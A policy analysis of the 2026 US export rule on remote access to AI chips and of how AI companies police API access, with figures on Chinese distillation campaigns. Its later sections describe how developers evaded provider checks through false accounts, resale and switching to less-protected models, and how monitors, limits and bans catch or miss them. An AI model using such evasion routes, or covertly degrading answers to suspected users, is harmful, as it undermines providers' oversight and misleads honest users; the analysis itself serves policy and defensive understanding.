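The main control in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. BIS's text covers such data centres "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the control as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

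Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 2,000 AI chips from a server maker in Taiwan. Shipping them to Johor is a reexport under undisputed definitions. The server maker needs a licence for the shipment if it knows that the operator has promised the chips' capacity to ByteDance. BIS can prevent the rental by refusing that licence, without deciding whether renting out a chip is an export.

BIS has long used end-use controls like this one for goods that might go into missiles or chemical weapons. It could therefore issue the rule without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) or withdrawing its own 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity is outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning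 it.

One drawback of controlling the chips is that a Chinese company could apparently still rent them in the United States. If an American cloud company buys chips and installs them in Virginia, nobody exports, reexports or transfers them within a foreign country, and BIS itself describes the control as one on "overseas data centers". Either version of RASA would have let BIS regulate a customer in Shanghai who used chips in Virginia. This gap may matter less than it seems, because American agencies can more easily watch the customers of data centres in the United States.

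"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR. BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or D:5 countries. That inquiry is wider than the licence test, which depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. For example, a company run from Singapore but personally owned by three founders in Shenzhen may have no Chinese parent company. The supplier would have to find out about the founders and decide whether the Singapore headquarters is real.

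BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It already reviews some sales to China itself this way. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said it aimed to align the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments.

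### How many chips reach the threshold

The volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to ECCN 3A090, the control-list entry for advanced AI chips, define the TPP of a single chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the product of the first two terms is the speed on the data sheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Higher speeds that a chip reaches by skipping zeros, a technique called sparsity, do not count.

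Nvidia's specifications give the H200 a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The newer B200 reaches 4,500 trillion without sparsity, for a TPP of 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Servers, at eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
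| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The large known deals far exceed this threshold. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan comes to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold if they were all B200s.

The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for the Singapore company's booking, 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size of run that Commerce once wanted cloud providers to report. Renting them at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.1 million a month. The rule therefore covers medium-sized customers that adapt existing models or run finished ones, as well as frontier developers. BIS intended this, since it wants to limit "training or running" advanced models.

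TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. Read literally, the threshold covers a customer who uses 1,000 H200s for one afternoon but not one who uses 700 for a year.

It is also unclear whether an operator must count each Chinese customer's use separately or add them all together. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies", which could mean all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H200s, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined use does. The firm lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for industry comments. Meanwhile, a cautious operator would add its Chinese customers together.

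### Linked sites, foreign-made servers and later changes

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Singapore company rents 400 H200s in Johor and 400 more at a linked site in Indonesia, the total is about 12.7 million TPP. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese companies from those that serve everyone else.

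This rule does not help when a customer rents 400 chips from each of two unconnected operators, because neither operator would necessarily know about the other's rental.

The control covers the chips in ECCN 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in ECCN 4A090 that contain them. It also covers products that have another classification, such as encryption equipment, but meet the same technical limits. Products assembled abroad are included. The EAR usually exempts foreign-made products with little controlled American content, but companies cannot rely on this exemption if they know that the chips will serve a Chinese company above the limit. BIS also kept a separate rule that extends the EAR to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. This matters because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

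Chips can also change use after they arrive. A Malaysian operator might buy 1,000 H200s for a local bank, lose the contract and rent them to a Chinese company instead. The chips stay in the same racks, but the EAR treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. The operator now needs a licence for that transfer, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS took a similar approach in its May 2025 policy statement, but only for models intended for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November rule extends it to commercial customers.

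This part of the rule comes closest to regulating the service itself. The operator does nothing new except let a different customer log in, and it needs permission to do so because of who that customer is. Legally, though, BIS is still controlling a chip in a foreign country, and it can do so only because that chip is subject to the EAR.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS took an average of 62 days to decide on licence applications in fiscal year 2025. At that pace, an operator would have to apply by 17 December 2026, and a rush of applications could make the wait longer.

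Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this threat because it is hard to identify the export or transfer that a licence for an existing rental would authorise. Such a rental involves no new shipment and no obvious change of use. But BIS can stop the operator from getting more chips, and a data centre that cannot buy the next generation will soon lose its other customers too.

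BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could benefit ByteDance, the Chinese parent of the original TikTok business, and Alibaba, which runs online shops.

The exemption is hard to enforce because a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another. To rely on it safely, an operator would need safeguards beyond its usage meter, such as contractual promises, a right to inspect the customer's programs, or technical monitoring that many customers would resist.

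### Licences for five more countries

Separately from section 744.24, companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

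Commerce earlier considered a broader plan that also covered Norway and South Africa, according to a report from The Information relayed by 황 (2026) in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, an article on the South Korean news site iNews24. Neither country is among the five in the final text.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need these country licences if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. This exemption gives American cloud companies in Johor an advantage over Malaysian ones, which have to apply for every shipment. It covers only the country requirement, so section 744.24 still applies if the American company Oracle wants more chips in Malaysia to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

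BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the export-control system. These threats could make up for some of the inspections BIS cannot carry out itself, because Malaysian officials can visit a data centre in Johor far more easily than an American agency can.

### The rule applied to the Singapore company

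The Singapore company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence to buy advanced chips. The table shows how the new rule affects the company when it rents those chips or uses a hosted model. The table covers only section 744.24, so a supplier might also need a country licence.

| What the company does | Licence under section 744.24? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for 50,000 H200s that a Malaysian operator has yet to import | Yes, for whoever knowingly ships the chips | About 792 million TPP, or 66 times the threshold |
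| Rents 700 H200s from an operator with no other Chinese customers | No | About 11.1 million TPP |
| Takes over 1,000 H200s that the operator had used for a local bank | Yes, for the operator | A change of use, to about 15.8 million TPP |
| Keeps 1,000 H200s that it has rented since 2025 | BIS requires the operator to obtain one by 17 February 2027 | The provision on existing services |
| Uses 1,000 H200s only to recommend products in an online shop | No, if it meets the conditions | The recommender exemption |
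| Rents 50,000 H200s in Virginia | Apparently not | Nobody exports the chips |
| Sends occasional prompts to a hosted model | Almost certainly not | Far below the threshold, even if the rule covers prompts |

In all of these cases, the suppliers and operators must apply for permission, not the Singapore company that wants to use the chips. The suppliers and operators have more to lose from breaking American rules and usually own something BIS can withhold.

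### Prompts to a hosted model

If a provider runs its model in Virginia, section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese customer's prompts, for the same reason that it does not cover chips rented there. The section might cover the prompts if the provider runs the model on exported chips, for example in a data centre in Japan.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which gives BIS an argument for applying it to hosted models. The word "for" plainly makes it easier to cover intermediaries. If a Japanese contractor trains a model on behalf of a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is supplying computing power for the Shenzhen company, even if that company never logs in to the chips. A provider that runs its own model to answer the Shenzhen company's prompts is arguably doing the same on a smaller scale. BIS's stated concern about "running"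 advanced models, as well as training them, supports that reading.

A provider could answer that its customer buys text, not computing power. The customer cannot choose the program, load its own model or take away anything except the answers. BIS has addressed renting capacity and using hosted software in separate opinions since 2014, and it framed this rule around cloud access to chips. It could have mentioned chatbots if it had meant to regulate them. The provider's reading is more natural for ordinary API access, but the word "for" is broad enough to leave some doubt about very large customers.

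Most customers would fall below the threshold anyway. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If one H200 can produce 1,000 tokens a second, a round figure assumed here, a customer would need about 65 billion tokens a day to keep 758 of them busy, or 131 million answers of 500 tokens each. A popular Chinese app that relied on a foreign model might reach that volume, but an engineering firm asking for help with its designs would not.

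The provider of a shared service would also have to decide how much of its capacity to attribute to each customer, since thousands of users' prompts pass through the same chips. This is easier if the customer pays for reserved capacity. A contract that sets aside 1,000 H200s to run a model for one Chinese company is much like a rental, even if the provider chose the model.

TPP is also a poor measure of the risk from distillation. At the same assumed speed, generating a million answers of 500 tokens each would occupy 758 chips for about 11 minutes. A company could use very little computing power to collect enough material to help train a rival model.

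### Model weights leave the control list

The November rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. Morrison Foerster report that BIS removed most of it, including ECCN 4E091, the only control-list entry written for AI model weights.

Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR. A developer cannot knowingly send them to a prohibited user or for a prohibited purpose without a licence, and BIS can send the developer an is-informed letter. But unless another entry covers the weights, they presumably fall into EAR99, the category for unlisted items. In that case, a developer needs no licence to send them to an ordinary foreign customer.

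An operator in Malaysia therefore needs permission to rent the Singapore company 758 new H200s, but an American developer could probably, without permission, send it the weights of a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. Few leading developers would want to, since the company could then copy the model without limit. For closed models, commercial secrecy now provides much of the control that the list entry was supposed to provide.

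The repeal also slightly weakens the legal case for controls like the June order. Commerce could previously cite 4E091 as a sign that it regarded weights as technology. Removing the entry does not mean that BIS has changed its view, because it was abolishing the whole licensing system to which the entry belonged. But if Commerce issued another order on a model's weights, it would have to explain their classification without citing 4E091.

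### Megaspeed and the origins of the rule

Commerce finished the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major buyer of Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped to broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China, which was already illegal without a licence. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that they also suspect it of selling Chinese companies remote access to the chips. Before November, selling remote access was generally lawful if the chips stayed in an independent company's data centre abroad. The new country licences address the transfer of chips, and section 744.24 addresses remote access. These remain suspicions,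 but the case for closing the rental gap does not depend on them, since Chinese companies had been renting chips openly for years.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, had written the rule and directed the work on it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." According to 황, Axios had reported days earlier that President Trump ordered a crackdown on chip smuggling and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up. The announcement may reflect that disagreement, but BIS gave no explanation.

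### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS regulates future rentals and also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm advises operators to reassess their enforcement risk and consider objecting through trade associations or public comments.

Operators have good reason to dispute any claim that ordinary rentals already needed a licence. According to Wiley, American export controls did not previously stop data centres from offering remote access in places where the chips themselves could not be sent. Operators could also cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and point out that BIS limited its May 2025 warning to weapons and military intelligence.

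BIS's best argument would probably concern data centres built for a single Chinese customer. It might argue that the customer was the chips' real end user, so the supplier had needed a licence from the start. But an end user under the EAR must receive the item, and a company that only logs in has not received the chips. The argument would be stronger if the customer had chosen the hardware, paid for it in advance and controlled who entered the building.

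Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the rule without first inviting comments. The rule is already in force, but Commerce is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In early December 2026, the deadline for existing services was still more than two months away, so operators did not yet know how strictly BIS would apply the rule or how many licences it would grant.

### Lenders, data centres and Chinese developers

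Banks reacted before any deadline arrived. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 25 November on lending to data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although Bloomberg reported no cancellations. Lenders depend on years of rental income for repayment, and BIS can now stop that income by refusing a licence. Some banks want export-control clauses in the contracts before they will lend.

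Malaysia may suffer most. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister there, told Bloomberg shortly before the rule appeared that tighter controls would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres in the region. He expected effects in Thailand and Indonesia too, according to another iNews24 article, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). The Malaysian government said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Such a law could help local operators obtain licences, because BIS would have less reason to fear diversion.

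Chinese developers could lose a large share of their computing power, since by ChinaTalk's central estimates, chips rented abroad made up about 36 per cent of China's AI computing power. The actual loss should be smaller, because BIS can grant licences, some of the chips run recommender systems, and small rentals are below the threshold. Chinese companies might also move work to data centres in the United States or conceal their use by renting through companies without a Chinese parent. At home, those that stay within the rules can use Chinese chips or apply for licensed H200s, but they cannot readily replace the Blackwell chips they rent abroad.

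## Which enforcement tools work on a model used through an API

The November rule may cut Chinese developers off from many of the chips they rent, but it hardly affects the prompts they send to American models. For now, the model companies' own terms of service are the main restriction on those prompts. The companies choose which countries to serve, ask some customers for identification and close accounts that break the terms. In 2026 they published figures on how often Chinese AI developers had got past these checks, and these are the best evidence so far on which tools work.

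### The companies' own access rules

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and it may block or suspend accounts that use the API anywhere else. The list omits China, Hong Kong and Russia but includes Singapore, Afghanistan and Myanmar. Afghanistan and Myanmar are in the US government's Country Group D:5, so OpenAI has not simply copied the government's categories. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company also blocks customers whose payment method is from an unsupported country.

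If a provider restricts access only by a customer's location, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent can still use the model. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use its models to develop competing ones.

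If the Singapore company's Chinese parent holds 60 per cent of it, Anthropic will not serve it. If three founders in Shenzhen own the company personally, the 50 per cent test does not apply, because no Chinese company owns it, but Anthropic could still refuse under the broader wording about control. Fourteen months later, BIS adopted a test based on the customer's parent company, but only for large amounts of computing power, whereas Anthropic's test applies even to a customer who sends one prompt.

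Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms was the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and could affect hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). If that estimate is right, many Chinese-owned companies had been paying for Claude under their own names.

OpenAI also checks the identity of some customers. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply official documents and a tax or registration number. An individual may have to show a government-issued identity card and take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. But the check applies only to certain products and models that OpenAI considers sensitive, and a customer who fails it keeps their "existing access".

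### Distillation as a test of the checks

Distillation is a hard case for these rules because the customer only has to use the service normally. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small academic example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times.

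The American companies complain about much larger collections. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP in a memo of 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways round OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google published a report on distillation the same day, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cites it in written testimony to the committee.

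The table combines figures Anthropic has given for individual companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a June letter to senators (described in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026), and *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). An exchange is one prompt and its answer.

| Published | Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
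|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three companies | Not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | (as above) | Not given |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | (as above) | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 | April to June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day | May to July |
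| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |

The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, but the second is more than five times the first. Even at the peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 41 days to generate the additional exchanges. Either the campaign ran close to its peak for much of the summer, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

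Not every exchange was used to train a Chinese model. Anthropic writes that Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal systems, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic based the attributions on its own records, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute. But the totals include only what Anthropic detected, so the real numbers could be higher.

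The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI supported the companies in September. Their joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy.

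The advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The mistake is a reason to be careful with the advisory's other details, though it does not disprove the accusation.

### How much distillation explains

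American officials raised distillation at talks with Chinese officials in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the conduct might be theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic accused of distillation three months after the article appeared.

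Distillation is an ordinary technique, as the Chinese officials rightly say, and it is not in itself illegal. Anthropic uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. The American companies object to the use of false accounts and the breach of their terms. OpenAI's terms restrict using its answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission.

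The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If Washington is right, an access rule that stopped distillation would slow Chinese developers a great deal.

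The number of exchanges does not show how much they improved a model. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and compare the results. Anthropic says its experiments found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took. DeepSeek says in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it would be incomplete whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

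Chinese developers probably benefit from distillation, since they would hardly run campaigns of this size if the answers were useless to them. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers still need chips to train the student model.

### Thresholds and licences

A technical threshold works well for chips because a seller can check a chip's speed on the data sheet before shipping it. For a model, regulators could count the operations used in training, as BIS did in its repealed entry for model weights. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and would have nearly the same count, although Anthropic sells one to the public and restricts access to the other. Distillation makes the count even less reliable, because it can give a model some of a stronger model's abilities with much less computing power.

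Regulators could instead test what a model can do. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible thresholds for restricting a model based on such a test. An incremental-risk approach would restrict a model only if it gave an adversary something that other available models did not. A capability-based approach would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models had the same ability.

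The choice between the two approaches would have mattered in June, when Anthropic argued that eight other models could match the most serious result in the report behind the order. This defence is strong under the first approach but largely irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both. Restricting an ability that is already everywhere hurts American companies and their allies a lot and denies an adversary little, but a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late. The second approach is also easier to run because officials do not have to track every other model, and Hoefer expects this to push agencies towards the broader control.

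The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release under agreements with the developers. Hoefer writes that a published standard specifying which results lead to which restrictions is missing. With such a standard, developers could use a threshold to identify in advance which models need special care, but not which customers to refuse.

Licensing by country and end use works less well for a hosted model than for chips. BIS can hold up a shipment of chips while it examines the buyer, but it could not review every prompt. It could license customers instead, but it probably has no power under the existing regulations to require a licence for a prompt.

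End use is even harder to control, because the use that worries the government may begin after the user receives the model's answer. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). A model provider may not know that its answers have become training data for a weapon, whereas a chip seller at least knows that the buyer has the chip.

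A provider sometimes does not know who is using its model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including those of a user Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The user wanted surveillance footage of one person analyzed and thought Moonshot's Kimi model was doing it. An end-use statement from the account holder would not have revealed this user to Anthropic, and the user could not have declared an intention to use an American model.

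### Barred parties, location, nationality and ownership

A chip exporter checks its customer against the Entity List before shipping. Listing a company restricts the supply of items to it, but does not clearly prevent a provider from letting it use a model through an API. A sanctions listing would prevent this, because sanctions cover services.

Even a sanctions listing would have made little difference to the distillation campaigns. Anthropic's terms already excluded Alibaba, and the accounts were not in Alibaba's name. A listing would add penalties without making the customer easier to recognise. It would help more against a company that uses its real name, or an American reseller that knows whom it is serving.

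OFAC's settlements have made screening by location a minimum for online businesses. It is an easy way to turn away people who connect openly from Russia or Iran, but it is much less effective against an organised group. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot seemed to be in Singapore and Japan, where Claude is available.

No major provider seems to check nationality routinely, which is why Anthropic had to switch off two models for everybody in June. OpenAI's identity check would not have solved the problem, because it accepts driving licences, which usually do not show citizenship. A provider that required passports would still have the problems Anthropic had with green cards and business customers' staff.

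Ownership is the most useful of these facts for a provider worried about China. The loss of revenue suggests that Anthropic's bar affected customers who were open about their parent companies, but the bar did not stop the distillers. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba took place eight to eleven months after it took effect. An ownership test depends on what customers disclose, and a developer that plans to break the terms will not disclose a Chinese parent.

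### Records, audits and penalties

The EAR require exporters to keep records for five years. A chip seller's records show what it knew when it shipped the chips. A model provider's logs could be much more informative because they cover how customers use the model.

A provider can learn a lot about who is using its model from its logs. Anthropic used technical details of requests to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and match others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also identified MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Export officials rarely learn this much when they check on a shipment of chips after delivery.

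But a record helps only if somebody reads it and acts. SAP's internal auditors reported gaps in its download controls for years before the company acted. An outside audit of a model provider could test whether it investigates warning signs and keeps banned users out. The auditor would need access to at least some private conversations and would struggle to measure what the provider had missed.

Penalties work on providers, as the SAP and Microsoft cases suggest, because a provider has assets in the United States and wants to keep its business there. In a distillation campaign, however, the provider is the injured party. It could sue for breach of contract, and using some of the false identities may have been a crime, but an American court would have trouble enforcing a judgment against a developer in Hangzhou. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov,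 2026) reports that Anthropic has turned to the government for help.

The government's most effective penalty may be restricting access to goods. A Chinese developer that distils American models still wants American chips, and BIS can refuse licences for them or threaten the data centres that rent them out. In support of chip controls, Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so a shortage limits what a developer can do with the models' answers.

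### Monitoring, limits and account closure

When hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one request for help with data analysis, the provider has good reason to suspect that somebody is collecting training material, even though each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for these patterns, and it found every campaign in the table through such monitoring or through information from other companies.

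The method is much weaker when a developer collects only a small number of answers. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers from o1, which would hardly stand out among millions of ordinary requests. Each provider also sees only its own traffic, so it misses part of the collection when a developer divides its requests among several companies. The three agencies therefore recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers.

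A volume limit strict enough to obstruct a campaign of this size would also restrict legitimate heavy users. On its busiest day, the traffic Anthropic attributed to Alibaba came to roughly 850 exchanges per account, which a few programmers working with AI agents could easily match. With a limit of 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up the same pace, but Anthropic would have lost some of its best customers. A limit of 850 a day would still let a single account collect the Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers in six days.

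Closing an account works immediately, but only on that account. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon resumed through a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can close them all at once. When it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban customers who do not provide it. Most customers therefore avoid the check, but the method works only if Anthropic notices the signs.

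A provider can also make its answers less useful to a competitor. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because the full text is the most valuable training material. The agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers when they suspect distillation. This is riskier, because if the provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and an engineer could act on a degraded calculation.

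The best evidence that such safeguards work is Anthropic's account of Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking abilities. By this account, Zhipu gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, because they judged the protections there to be weaker. The safeguards therefore protected Fable, but the overall effect depended on the least protected model that was capable enough for Zhipu's purposes.

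Fable's protections also seem to have covered only hacking. In September, three months after Fable 5 first went on sale, the agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from it to train its own model, Kimi K3.

### Staged release and withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers exploited them. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

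Staged release solves much of the identification problem. A provider can investigate a few hundred customers, though not millions, and can sign contracts with them and monitor how they use the model. Staged release can also include allied countries, which a control on all foreign nationals cannot. The same approach let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations in June while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

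The results so far are encouraging but hard to verify. The campaigns described in Anthropic's September report mainly targeted its Opus models, which anyone in a supported country can buy, and the report describes none against Mythos. However, Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that this was part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

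Staged release limits access to a model's abilities only until someone else reproduces them. According to Chen and Zhang, Anthropic told senators in June that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Restricted access gives defenders time to repair their software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing, but this head start shrinks as other models improve.

Withdrawing a model is the most reliable way to stop its use, and in June it took Anthropic only hours. But withdrawal cuts off every user, from a Chinese intelligence officer to a hospital in Ohio, so it suits an emergency better than a lasting policy.

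### Duties that do not depend on delivery

Some American states regulate the developer of a powerful model instead of its customers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It counts a model as deployed when a third party can use, modify or copy it, so a developer has much the same duties whether it offers an API or publishes the weights.

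Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents. Both states can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

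These duties avoid most of the difficulties with export law. California does not have to decide whether a prompt is an export, and the developer does not have to know a user's nationality. The state only needs its courts to have jurisdiction over the developer, as they do over the leading American companies. Enforcing the law against a Chinese developer would be much harder.

But the duties do little to keep a foreign customer out. A report arrives after the incident, and SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Distillation does not involve taking the weights, so a developer could apparently detect 151 million exchanges by a foreign rival without having to report them to California. Incident reports are more useful for the problem behind the June order, a possible weakness in a model's safeguards, because officials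 could use them to compare developers before deciding what to restrict.

### What the checks cost

The most effective checks require the provider to know more about its customers. An honest user may have to submit an identity card and a selfie to use a model, and monitoring means that software, and sometimes people, examine private conversations. The logs can also contain sensitive information about people other than the account holder. When Xiaomi sent its own users' sessions through Claude, the sessions contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people who had not chosen to deal with Anthropic. Keeping more records for longer also increases the amount of data a thief could steal.

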